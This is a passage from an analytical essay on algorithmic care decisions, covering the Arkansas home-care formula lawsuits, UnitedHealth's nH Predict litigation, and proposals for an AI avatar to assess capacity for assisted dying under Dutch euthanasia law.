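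The department reviewed the programme in May 2016 and found that 47 percent of recipients, about 4,000 people, had lost hours. Officials said that many others had gained hours, but published no figures on the size of the gains or losses. Most of the roughly 100 people who went to Legal Aid had been getting at least 40 hours and had lost between 20 and 60 percent of them. People with the largest cuts were presumably the most likely to call a lawyer, so this was not a representative sample. But the formula's limits also disadvantaged people with heavy needs. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, most recipients were limited to fewer than 40 hours unless they met special criteria, such as needing a machine to breathe.

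### Errors that emerged in court

Legal Aid sued in federal court on behalf of Jacobs and Ledgerwood. During the trial, De Liban asked Fries to work through an assessment and sort the person into a group himself. Fries used Jacobs's answers and reached a different result from the state's software, which had put her in a less severe category. After a break, a lawyer for the state admitted the mistake.

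The company that supplied the software had used a version of the rules that left out problems with diabetes. Fries later estimated that this omission had harmed about 19 percent of recipients. He did not call it an error, because the choice between the two versions was close and New York used the same version as Arkansas. The company had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. Its president acknowledged this mistake.

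The cerebral palsy code did not do what the rules required. The diabetes version applied rules that an expert could defend, but apparently nobody in Arkansas had knowingly chosen that version. The head of the division that ran the programme testified that he did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it.

Some of De Liban's complaints concerned the criteria. One assessor recorded no foot problems for a person because that person was an amputee. For some people, a score of 3 instead of 4 on a single item meant dozens fewer hours of care a month. De Liban also said that catching pneumonia could move someone into a group that received less help, but Fries denied this.

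When officials learned of the cerebral palsy error, some suggested in emails that people who had not appealed had given up their right to contest the cuts. De Liban asked how anyone could have appealed over a software fault that the department itself had not noticed. One official eventually wrote that compensating people for the missing care felt like the right thing to do.

### What the courts held

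In 2016 the federal judge, D. Price Marshall, ordered the department to restore Jacobs's hours until it explained in writing the specific reasons for changing them. The department promised to fix its notices for everyone. Dobbs got her hours back, but lost them again once the department improved its notices and resumed using the formula.

Ledgerwood and six others then sued in state court. They alleged an average cut of 43 percent in their hours, and argued that the department had not properly told the public what it was changing when it adopted the formula. Judge Wendell Griffen temporarily barred the department from reducing their hours. The state Supreme Court upheld his order in 2017, finding that the plaintiffs faced irreparable harm and were likely to win, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*.

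In May 2018 Griffen ruled that the department had given inadequate notice, and barred it from using the formula for anyone until it adopted the rule properly. The department brought the formula back within days through an emergency rule, and Griffen held it in contempt. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that the Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding in April 2019 by five votes to two, reasoning that an emergency rule counted as proper adoption. By then the department had held five public hearings and adopted a permanent rule, and Griffen had let it use the formula again.

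These rulings required the department to explain itself to Jacobs and to the public, after which it could keep the formula. None of them held that the hours were too low or that a nurse had to set them. Notice still mattered because it gave people a chance to object and led to the trial at which Fries found the mistake, but a person who has lost 24 hours of help has to manage without them even if she understands why.

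De Liban wanted the nurses to set the hours again. The federal agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid rejected this in 2018. One of its officials wrote that it would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". De Liban replied that federal regulations did not require an algorithm, and that the official might not have known all the facts. California legislators later took almost the opposite approach to private insurers, requiring a clinician to decide when care is unnecessary.

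Arkansas replaced the formula in January 2019 with a different assessment system. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the plaintiffs' side, claims that the new system found 30 percent of recipients ineligible for any help. Three of them appealed at once but went without care for several months while they waited. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023), the department paid $460,000 to settle their lawsuit and agreed to continue benefits automatically during an appeal unless the person opted out. This safeguard works even if nobody understands the algorithm, because the state has to keep paying for care however long the appeal takes.

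### What nH Predict estimates

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that receive public money to cover older Americans. After a hospital stay, a member may need several weeks of rehabilitation in a nursing home. The insurer pays for as long as it considers the care necessary, then sends a notice that coverage will end.

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth developed the tool nH Predict. Longreads, summarising an investigation by the health news site STAT, says the tool's reports assess a patient's mobility and cognitive capacity and predict how much care she will need, how long she will stay and when she will leave. The tool compares her with a database of about six million patients, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*.

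The time a patient is predicted to stay can differ from the time she needs. Suppose half of all patients like her go home within 20 days and half stay longer. Twenty days is a good estimate of a typical stay, but a plan that stopped paying on day 20 would end coverage for about half of these patients before they went home. Past stays may also have been short because an insurer stopped paying or a daughter could help at home. A model trained on such records could accurately predict when patients leave without showing whether they are ready to leave.

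### The Lokken lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. His estate alleges that UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days because of an algorithm called nH Predict. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. The estate and other plaintiffs sued in November 2023 and want to represent everyone the company treated the same way.

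They allege that the company used the tool in place of doctors, knowing that about 90 percent of denials were overturned on appeal but only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. HEALTH CARE un-covered also reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the tool's projection, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If the target applied to each patient, a 20-day projection would leave less than five hours' leeway. If it applied to an average, staff who extended one patient's stay would have to shorten another's.

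UnitedHealth Group denies any liability in its *Second Amended Answer to Amended Complaint* (2026). It also rejects as a "faulty premise" the claim that nH Predict makes coverage decisions, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). The two sides therefore disagree about the level of delegation. The company says the tool only informs people, while the plaintiffs allege that in practice it decides. It would help to know how often staff departed from the projected date and what happened to them when they did, since the job title of whoever signed the notice will not settle the question.

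Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the claims because federal law overrides them. He let the breach-of-contract claims continue because the company's policy documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The remaining claims therefore depend on a contractual promise of human judgement, not on Susienka's argument that patients are owed it regardless. An insurer that stopped making the promise might avoid such claims, but it would still have to follow Medicare's rules. Casey Ross, one of the STAT reporters, said in Marketplace's *When a senior is ill, can an algorithm decide length of care* that those rules now forbid plans to make these decisions with proprietary algorithms and require a human to be involved.

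According to the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), one measure of damages is the amount members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the review they had been promised and had paid for. On that theory, they presumably lost something even if a doctor would have reached the same answer. The company has responded with the filed-rate doctrine, which can stop courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator by awarding damages.

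In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered the company to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and how managers assessed the staff who recommended care. The plaintiffs may learn from these what managers told their staff. But the judge did not order the company to release the tool's data, rules, source code or underlying medical guidelines, so the plaintiffs cannot recalculate Lokken's result as Fries recalculated Jacobs's.

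By the autumn of 2026, no court had decided whether the main allegations were true. In May, Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask for class-action status and set about 6 December 2027 as the date for the case to be ready for trial. Those dates may change. On 1 September she let the company add its new defence, extended a deadline for the plaintiffs' experts, and asked both sides to propose changes to the rest of the timetable (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that patients suing Cigna want to represent three million people.

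### What the denial and appeal figures can show

A US Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9 percent of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7 percent in 2022. Elkins cites the report as evidence that the denial rate more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing is a good reason to demand documents, but it doesn't prove the tool caused the rise. The pandemic disrupted hospital care in the same years, and managers could have raised the denial rate by changing their instructions to human reviewers.

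The alleged 90 percent reversal rate is even harder to interpret. Out of 100,000 patients refused coverage, 200 would appeal and 180 would win. Nobody would have checked the other 99,800 refusals, so the share of all refusals that were mistaken could be anywhere from near zero to near 100 percent. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, and some may win because they send in records the insurer had not seen.

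HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that Medicare Advantage plans together refused 3.2 million requests for prior authorisation (approval before treatment) in 2023. Patients or doctors appealed about 12 percent of the refusals and won more than 80 percent of those appeals. Appeals therefore overturned nearly one in ten of all refusals (0.12 × 0.80 = 0.096), and some of the refusals that nobody appealed may also have been wrong.

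Checking a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed, gives a better estimate of how often insurers wrongly refuse care. The inspector general of the US health department checked a sample from one week in June 2019 and found that 13 percent of refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. Insurers were therefore wrongly refusing care without nH Predict, which UnitedHealth told the Minnesota court it did not use until July 2019. Because of that date, the estimate does not measure the tool's performance at the company.

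In Arkansas, appeals nearly always failed. De Liban counted 196 at one point before the federal ruling, of which only nine had succeeded, mostly on procedural grounds. The low success rate did not show that the formula was accurate, because the software contained errors that neither the recipients nor the hearing officers knew about.

### Prior authorisation in traditional Medicare

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays for care directly, has rarely required prior authorisation. It did fewer than 400,000 such reviews in 2023, while private Medicare plans did nearly 50 million. In January 2026 the federal government began a six-year pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for a short list of treatments that officials consider prone to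 waste, such as skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and some knee surgery. Doctors can skip the advance request, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

A licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse payment, as under the California law. But the companies receive a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for quality, so the clinician who is supposed to protect patients from the software works for a business that can earn more when she agrees with a refusal. She may still judge honestly, and some of the treatments on the list probably are overused. Clinicians with no share in the savings could check a random sample of refusals, as the inspector general did. They should also check approvals, because otherwise the companies could look accurate by approving everything.

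### Nurses compared with the formula

Arkansas officials said that leaving hours to nurses had invited favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The fear was reasonable, given how the Seattle committee chose its patients, but recipients pointed to a lack of evidence of either in Arkansas, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*. At Griffen's order, the department published how many assessments nurses had carried out before 2016 (Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*). Those counts don't show whether two nurses would have given the same person the same hours. To find out, the department would have needed to send two nurses separately to the same homes and compare the hours they assigned.

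Assessors could still differ under the formula, because a nurse chose the scores. De Liban said he had seen the same people get wildly different scores when their condition had not changed, although Fries said studies suggest this is rare. Fixed groups can also magnify a small disagreement. Suppose two nurses with discretion would give a man 30 and 32 hours. Under a formula, one might score his need for help with eating as 3 and the other as 4, and he would get either 24 hours or 34. If both scores fell on the same side of the threshold, the disagreement would not affect his hours. Such a formula makes hours more consistent for most people but less consistent for those near a threshold.

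Ross told Marketplace that an algorithm repeats its mistakes across millions of people, whereas human reviewers make theirs case by case. Correcting an algorithm once can also help everyone, but only if officials look beyond the individual case. Tech Policy Press' *Automation and the Fight for Care* points out that when someone wins an appeal over home care, the algorithm usually stays the same and the next person has to appeal too.

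### What better specification would cure

Better specification and testing would have prevented the coding errors in Arkansas. Before the department cut anyone's hours, Fries or a colleague could have sorted a few hundred people by hand, including extra cases of conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and compared the results with the software's. The designers could also have added a question about missing limbs and replaced the sharp boundaries between groups with a gradual scale. Jennifer Oliva, a law professor, wants regulators to require safety checks before insurers use coverage algorithms, according to The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care* (2026).

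Even a perfect formula could only have divided the hours the state was willing to fund. De Liban thought the larger problem was that people did not get enough help. Fries replied that one could argue for a lot more care, but that an algorithm lets officials do what they can with the money they have. That is a fair defence of the formula, but it doesn't justify the budget. It is also unclear whether the cuts saved money. Legal Aid cites state estimates that a person in ARChoices cost about $18,200 a year in total and a person in an institution about $50,100. At a hypothetical saving of $3,000 per person a year, the cuts would save nothing if one in ten of the people affected had to move into a nursing home.

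If naviHealth did discipline staff for departing from nH Predict's projections, the staff had a reason to treat those projections as limits, and more accurate predictions would not have changed that. Replacing the tool with doctors would not remove the insurer's interest in short stays either, because Medicare pays the insurer a fixed amount for each member. An insurer could instead judge its staff by whether patients fell or returned to hospital after coverage ended.

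Officials also have to explain a formula, even if it is a good one. Around 2011, Idaho introduced a formula for disabled people's care that cut some people's funds by as much as 42 percent, and the state refused to disclose it, calling it a trade secret. People could appeal to a human being, but those who heard the appeals said they lacked both the authority and the expertise to question the result. Jacobs's son could see that his mother needed more than 35 hours, but he had no way to show that the software had put her in the wrong group. Fries thinks people don't need to understand such systems and remarks that his washing machine isn't simple either, but he can tell whether a washing machine works by checking that the clothes are clean.

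A list of the answers that put her in her group, and the change that would have moved her to another, would have given him something to check without following all 16 pages of rules. The department later began telling people which of their answers had changed since the previous year. That helps people whose answers are wrong, but not those with accurate answers whose group gets too little.

Only someone with the power to depart from the formula could have helped in that case. The assessor who visited Dobbs could see her stiff hands and hear her explain why 32 hours was not enough, but had no authority to add more. Fries had advised states to leave people some room to adjust the results and to phase in cuts, and he said Arkansas ignored him. The state could have let nurses add hours if they gave a written reason, and set aside part of the budget for this. Officials could then have compared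 the nurses' reasons to catch favouritism and learn what the formula kept missing.

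## Assisted dying and machine assessment of eligibility

Arkansas made a formula's output decisive, but under Dutch euthanasia law a patient cannot have help to die unless a doctor is convinced by her case, however strong it is. Philip Nitschke, an Australian campaigner, wants to take doctors out of the assessment and let a conversational program decide who is competent to choose death.

### The Dutch criteria

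Euthanasia is still a crime in the Netherlands. Since 2002 the law has exempted doctors who meet six due-care criteria and report what they did to one of five regional review committees. The committees explain how they apply the criteria in Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie's *EuthanasieCode* (2026), which uses "euthanasia" for assisted suicide as well. The doctor must:

1. be convinced that the patient's request is voluntary and well considered;
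2. be convinced that the patient's suffering is unbearable and has no prospect of improvement;
3. have informed the patient about her situation and prospects;
4. have concluded, together with the patient, that there is no reasonable alternative;
5. have consulted at least one independent doctor, who sees the patient and gives a written opinion;
6. carry out the procedure with due medical care.

The patient need not be dying, and her illness may be psychiatric.

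For the third, fifth and sixth criteria, the committees check whether the doctor did what the law requires. For the other three, they ask whether he could reasonably have been convinced that the criteria were met. He must reach that conviction himself. The English version of the Regional Euthanasia Review Committees' *Euthanasia Code 2022* (2022) says he must have "personally determined" that the patient meets the criteria. He may also refuse a request, because Dutch patients have no right to euthanasia.

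A program that decided alone could not satisfy this law. Neither could a doctor who approved a program's verdict without forming his own view, so the law requires more than the general rules on automated decisions do. It does allow programs that only inform the doctor. Bioethics Today's *The ‘Sarco Suicide Pod’ and Beyond* suggests that AI could analyse a patient's data and point out alternatives, which would help with the fourth criterion. If the program suggested a useless treatment, the doctor and patient could discuss and reject it.

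The patient must make the request herself. Relatives and legal representatives cannot make it for her, so a preference predictor could not either, however accurate. She may use a speech computer or squeeze the doctor's hand, and if she can no longer express her wishes, a directive she wrote while competent can replace an oral request. Harish Rana would not have qualified, because he had left no request and the committees in principle rule out euthanasia for a patient who is no longer conscious of suffering, even if relatives find the patient's condition degrading.

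*Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* explains why the law gives this role to doctors. Dutch courts first excused euthanasia because a doctor with a severely suffering patient can face conflicting duties to preserve life and to relieve suffering. Access to euthanasia therefore depends on the doctor's duty to help as well as on the patient's autonomy. A program has no duty to preserve life or relieve suffering, so it cannot face the conflict that justified excusing doctors.

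That argument applies only to laws like the Dutch one. Oregon requires a terminal illness that will probably cause death within six months, but does not require unbearable suffering. Provided the patient has capacity and makes the request voluntarily, eligibility there depends mainly on a prognosis, which a model might estimate well. The Dutch legislature wrote a human judgement into its law, but other legislatures can leave it out, so the wording of a statute cannot show that patients are morally owed such a judgement.

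### Nitschke's proposal

Nitschke is a physician who founded the campaign group Exit International. In 1996 he became the first doctor to help a patient die under a voluntary euthanasia law, in Australia's Northern Territory. In a Euronews interview, *The inventor of the 'suicide pod' says AI should decide* (Farrant, 2026), he proposed that an avatar would talk with the person and decide whether she had mental capacity, which is delegation at the highest level. If she passed, the result would be valid for 24 hours, after which she would have to retake the test. Nitschke says that early versions of the software work, but nobody independent has validated them. For now he hopes to run them alongside psychiatric assessments.

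His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Any adult with mental capacity who wants to die has a right to do so, and doctors should not be giving or refusing permission.
2. The only thing anyone needs to assess is therefore capacity.
3. Psychiatrists assess capacity inconsistently and bring their own preconceptions to it.
4. A program could be more neutral.

The argument depends mostly on its first step, which removes the question of suffering so that neither a person nor a machine has to answer it. Better software gives no reason to accept that step, and people who do accept it might still want a person to assess capacity.

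Nitschke's device has reportedly been used once, in Switzerland in September 2024, by a 64-year-old American woman. Thubron reports in *The Swiss suicide pod now uses AI to decide* that, according to Nitschke, a Dutch psychiatrist had assessed her first and the AI test was not yet working. Her death therefore provides no evidence about machine assessment. Swiss police opened criminal proceedings, and the authorities later said that the device was incompatible with Swiss law.

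Nitschke told Euronews that he did not think he had found a single psychiatrist who liked the idea. Critics fear that a program would mistake emotional distress for informed consent. Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automation, told Euronews in 2021 that such systems learn from past data, may entrench existing inequalities, and reach decisions in ways we cannot see. Nitschke accepts that the software may be biased and says his group can try to remove the bias.

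The worry about distress has a clinical basis. In *“Assisted dying” and the psychiatric reality of death*, Charlotte Wilson Jones (2026) draws on three decades as a psychiatrist, including years in a hospice. She writes that hopelessness and the sense of being a burden can change dramatically even when the physical illness does not, and cites estimates that between 25 and 77 percent of terminally ill patients have major depression. A range that wide suggests that researchers are studying very different patients or measuring different things.

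Wilson Jones's warning applies to human assessors too, since she is writing about a bill for England and Wales under which people would assess eligibility. But a doctor who suspects depression can treat it and talk to the patient again in a month. As Nitschke describes it, his avatar only gives a verdict. His developers could make it refer doubtful cases to someone, but the obvious choice would be the psychiatrists he wants to replace.

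### How often assessors disagree

Assessors can disagree about the same patient, though Nitschke exaggerates when he says that one "seeing three different psychiatrists, gets four different answers". *Euthanasia in Dementia* describes the first Dutch case of euthanasia in early dementia, in 2004. A 65-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease had asked his doctor for euthanasia repeatedly for a year. The doctor was convinced that his suffering was unbearable and that he had the capacity to decide. The independent consultant agreed that the man suffered greatly from his dependence and from knowing that he would get worse, but could not accept that the suffering was unbearable. The consultant also doubted his capacity, because he could not reason coherently during the visit.

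Scott Kim and colleagues reported in 2016 that the doctors consulted had disagreed in 16 (24 percent) of 66 Dutch cases of euthanasia for psychiatric conditions, mostly from 2011 to 2014. Kim, Samuel Doernberg and John Peteet then examined what the reports on the same cases recorded about capacity. Doctors had disagreed about it in eight cases (12 percent), and more than half of the reports contained only an overall verdict, with no explanation of how the patient had shown the necessary abilities. *Euthanasia and assisted suicide for people with an intellectual disability* quotes Kim's group as concluding that these requests often need "considerable physician judgement" and that the review committees generally defer to it.

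These percentages do not measure how often two psychiatrists would disagree about the same person. Euthanasia went ahead in all 66 cases, so the sample excludes requests that failed because a consultant objected. The committees also publish only a selection of cases, as Bosma, Mink and colleagues note in *The Dutch practice of euthanasia and assisted suicide* (2024). In addition, a consultant who has read a colleague's opinion is not judging independently.

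Experiments on other medical decisions measure disagreement more directly. In 1997 Daniel Marson and colleagues showed five experienced doctors the same recorded interviews with older people and asked whether each person could consent to treatment. The doctors agreed 98 percent of the time about healthy people but only 56 percent of the time about people with mild Alzheimer's disease. In a 2005 study by Ruth Cairns and colleagues, two interviewers separately assessed the same 55 psychiatric inpatients using a structured interview. Their agreement was high, at 0.82 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

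Nitschke is therefore right that unaided judgements of capacity can be unreliable in difficult cases. But Cairns's interviewers were people, and a common set of questions seems to have helped them. A law could require such an interview without involving a machine. Neither experiment involved a request to die, where assessors' moral views might divide them more.

Psychiatrists are also less central to the existing system than Nitschke suggests. *Assisted death in eating disorders* reports that in 2022 Oregon's doctors referred only three patients, less than 1 percent, for a psychiatric assessment. Doctors with no special training in psychiatry decided most requests there. The avatar might compare better with those doctors than with psychiatrists, but the finding could equally support sending more patients to psychiatrists.

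Disagreement between assessors can also be useful. Suppose a doctor wrongly approves 30 of every 100 applicants who lack capacity. If a second doctor has the same error rate and makes her mistakes independently, only 9 of the 100 will get both approvals. A program that wrongly approved 20 would do better than either doctor but worse than the pair, and running it again would not help if it gave the same answers. Requiring two approvals also increases wrongful refusals. If each doctor wrongly refuses 10 percent of the people who do have capacity, the two together will refuse 19 percent. Real doctors also tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the benefit would be smaller than in this example. Still, a second opinion works only because the second person might disagree, and using one program to assess every applicant would remove that possibility.

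### What a program could test

Under the Dutch guidance, a patient has capacity to request euthanasia if she can communicate intelligibly about her request, understand the medical information, grasp what her situation, euthanasia and the alternatives mean for her, and explain why she wants to die.

Understanding is the easiest to test. A program could ask her to describe her prognosis in her own words and compare the answer with her records, and it may do this better than a hurried doctor. It could give her time to answer, use her first language, and repeat the test on several days, which would be valuable because capacity can fluctuate with symptoms.

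Testing whether a patient understands what the facts mean for her is harder than testing whether she knows them. A woman with depression may correctly say that a treatment helps most people, but add that it will not help her. Her hopelessness may be a symptom if she has never tried the treatment, but she may be realistic if six similar ones have failed. A program with her full history could distinguish these two cases, but many patients will have tried two or three treatments, and experienced psychiatrists will disagree about those patients.

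Assessors also have to decide how sure they need to be that a person has capacity. *Assisted death in eating disorders* describes capacity as a matter of degree and says that riskier decisions call for more evidence of it. Deciding how much more is a moral choice, because a lower threshold risks helping someone to die who could not properly decide, and a higher one risks turning away someone who could. Each psychiatrist now makes that choice, perhaps without noticing. Nitschke's developers would make it once for everybody, which would be more consistent, and others could criticise the threshold if the developers published it.

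A more radical objection applies to human assessors as well. Normally an assessor tells a patient about two options, such as two treatments or two places to live, and checks that she can weigh them. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity decisions to end ones own life* (2025), a set of slides on the English bill, argues that this cannot work when the options are living and not living, because nobody experiences not living. The assessor would have no information to give about it and so could not test whether the patient had understood. This argument seems to rule out assessing a patient who refuses a ventilator, since she also chooses not to live, yet doctors do assess her capacity to refuse. They can ask what she understands about her illness, the care available and how she might feel in a month, and they could ask the same of someone who requests help to die.

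Nitschke argues that psychiatrists are unreliable judges of capacity, which makes his avatar difficult to validate. The obvious trial would compare its verdicts with theirs. If he is right, a program that matched psychiatrists would be unreliable too, and when it differed from them nobody could tell which verdict was correct, because no blood test can measure capacity. Researchers could still test the program on recorded interviews about which a large panel was unanimous. They could also check whether its verdict changed when the same person spoke in dialect, or after a friend had coached her. Passing these tests would show that the program was competent in clear cases, which are the ones where doctors need the least help.

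English law also requires support for the person deciding, which a simple test would not provide. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, the ‘support principle’ and assisted dying* (2026) points out that the bill for England and Wales, which was due back in the House of Commons on 11 September 2026, refers directly to the Mental Capacity Act 2005 and so imports its "support principle". Under that principle, nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until they have taken all practicable steps to help him. A man with a learning disability might misunderstand a standard question but follow it with pictures and his sister beside him. A language model could reword the question as often as he liked. It might also supply so much of the answer that he only had to agree, as might a human helper.

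### Whether suffering is unbearable

The committees treat the two parts of the second Dutch criterion differently. According to RTE's *Euthanasia in the Netherlands*, their official English account, doctors can establish with reasonable objectivity that there is no prospect of improvement, because this depends on diagnosis, prognosis and the remaining treatments. An algorithm could help with this assessment as it does with any prognosis, although the doctor must also consider how heavily further treatment would burden this patient.

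Whether suffering is unbearable depends on the patient's history, personality and values, so an illness that one patient can bear may be unbearable for another. The suffering must still be "palpable to the physician", who has to see the situation from the patient's point of view and later convince a committee that they did so.

Even if the patient is the authority on her own suffering, a doctor must also be convinced of it, probably because he is the one who would end her life. He would do so out of a duty to relieve suffering, and he can hardly do that in good conscience if he sees no suffering that would justify it. Susienka similarly argues that patients are owed someone who bears the moral weight of a decision. A program might predict from a patient's diary that nine doctors in ten would find her suffering palpable. That would help her judge her chances, but no doctor would yet have been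 convinced.

The requirement also makes patients depend on what a particular doctor can imagine. *Public and physicians' support for euthanasia in people suffering from psychiatric disorders* reports that in 2011 only 34 percent of Dutch physicians could conceive of performing euthanasia for a psychiatric disorder, compared with more than 80 percent for cancer or another severe physical disease. The law treats the two alike. Doctors granted about 5 percent of psychiatric requests. Many may have refused because they thought there were treatments left to try, so the figures do not prove prejudice. But two patients who suffer equally may get different answers because doctors find one patient's illness easier to imagine.

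A program could reduce this unfairness without making the decision. It could assemble what a patient had said about her illness over several years, so that a doctor who met her on a good day, or who had never treated anyone like her, had more information. She would have to agree to this and should be able to correct the result. Replacing the doctor's conviction with a numerical score would make assessments more consistent, but someone would first have to decide how much suffering is too much for a person to bear, which the Dutch criterion deliberately leaves to each patient and her doctor.

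### The disability critique

Many disabled campaigners object to the eligibility criteria themselves. If a healthy young woman says she wants to die, doctors try to prevent it, but if a disabled woman says the same, the criteria may treat her disability as a good reason. On this view, the law implies that some lives are less worth protecting, and it makes little difference whether a doctor or an avatar applies it.

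The Dutch guidance gives these critics some support. It counts growing dependence and a sense of lost dignity as sources of suffering, and accepts that a combination of conditions such as poor sight, poor hearing and worn joints can make suffering unbearable. Many people live well with all of these. Dependence also becomes harder to bear when help is scarce. Someone who lost as many hours of care as Tammy Dobbs did in Arkansas might come to find life unbearable because of that loss, and restoring the hours would remove the reason.

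Defenders answer that nobody ranks lives under such a law, because only the patient's own experience counts and only she can ask. Poor hearing, for example, may contribute to one patient's unbearable suffering but matter little to another. The Dutch government, defending its bill around 2000, told parliament that care for sick and weak people would always come first. According to the parliamentary papers published by Officiële bekendmakingen, it also said that a climate must never arise in which people feel driven to ask for death because they think themselves superfluous and a burden. It said an explicit, voluntary and well-considered request would always be necessary.

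That is a strong answer for competent adults, though the present guidance complicates it. A request can still be voluntary if the patient makes it partly because she feels she is a burden, and that feeling can count towards her suffering. The committees' position is reasonable, since people may care about their families and still choose freely. But a doctor then has to judge whether the patient is expressing her own values or repeating an impression she got from an exhausted son. The guidance advises the doctor to speak to her alone if relatives intrude. An avatar could do the same, but it might have no information about who had brought her to the screen.

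Refusing disabled people assisted dying may also wrong them. *Euthanasia and assisted suicide for people with an intellectual disability* examines nine Dutch cases from 2012 to 2016 that involved intellectual disability or autism. It says that where euthanasia is a widely accepted option, there should be clear and compelling reasons for denying it to someone in this group. It also stresses how hard doctors find it to apply the criteria to such patients.

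Automation would weaken the defenders' answer. A model trained on past approvals would learn which diagnoses and disabilities were associated with approval, and would raise its estimate of eligibility for the next person who had them. This would come close to the ranking of conditions that defenders say the law avoids. Leaving out the diagnosis would not help much, since the model could infer it from the patient's medication.

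Dutch law accepts euthanasia requests only from the age of 12, so the review committees regard ending a younger child's life as termination without a request, outside the euthanasia act. Since February 2024 a separate regulation has covered children between 1 and 12. The government meant it for a small number of incurably ill children whose suffering palliative care cannot relieve. The parents must consent, and the doctor must be convinced that the suffering is unbearable and hopeless.

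The patient here cannot be the judge of his own suffering, so the doctor and parents have to judge it from outside. Critics fear that they will mistake severe disability for misery, particularly in a child who has never spoken. Defenders reply that the decision is about the child's suffering, not the worth of his life, and that waiting for him to die in distress is also a choice adults make for him. This reply is persuasive when he is plainly in agony and close to death, but weaker when adults infer his suffering from what they imagine his life is like.

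Software that recognised signs of pain in a non-speaking child's face or movements might show that a child whom doctors thought peaceful was in pain, or that a severely disabled child they believed was suffering was usually content. Researchers would have to test it on children with the same disabilities, because their expressions may be unusual. Even if the software measured pain accurately, someone would still have to judge how much pain makes ending a child's life permissible, and the child cannot make that judgement.

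### Whether irreversibility requires a human

Assisted dying cannot be undone, which is certainly a reason for care. The Dutch guidance connects this irreversibility to the fourth criterion, on the ground that less drastic ways to relieve the suffering should come first. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to look for alternatives. People often cite it as a reason that a machine must not make the decision, but it does not by itself determine who should look for those alternatives.

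If a program made fewer mistaken approvals than doctors do, irreversibility would count in its favour, because each mistake it avoided would have been permanent. Some irreversible decisions also do not require a person to choose, such as allocating the last ventilator by lottery. A wrongful refusal also has lasting effects. The patient can ask again next month, but she cannot get back a month spent in agony, and she may die before anyone considers her second request.

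Irreversibility makes it harder to judge how good an assessor is. If an official wrongly cuts someone's care, a lawyer will eventually challenge the decision. People whom a program wrongly approved for assisted death cannot complain or take part in a follow-up study, but those it wrongly refused can. Its developers would therefore hear mainly that it was too strict, and might relax it. Doctors' feedback is skewed in the same way. The Dutch committees review each case only after the patient has died, and they handle about 95 percent of reports online without a meeting. Regulators thus have good reason to demand convincing evidence before any program is first used. Nitschke has not published such evidence, but his critics cannot assume that nobody ever will.

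A better argument for a human assessor concerns what happens after the assessment. A patient may change her mind at any moment before she dies, and the person with her should be able to notice and stop. Dutch doctors have to be present or close by, and the doctor who assessed the request also carries it out, so he can still refuse if she hesitates. Nitschke's 24-hour pass would separate the assessment from the death, since the avatar's approval would remain valid even if her wish to die had faded by the evening. He could shorten the period, add another conversation, or perhaps train the avatar to detect hesitation. She might still find it easier to tell a person who had come to know her that she was no longer sure.
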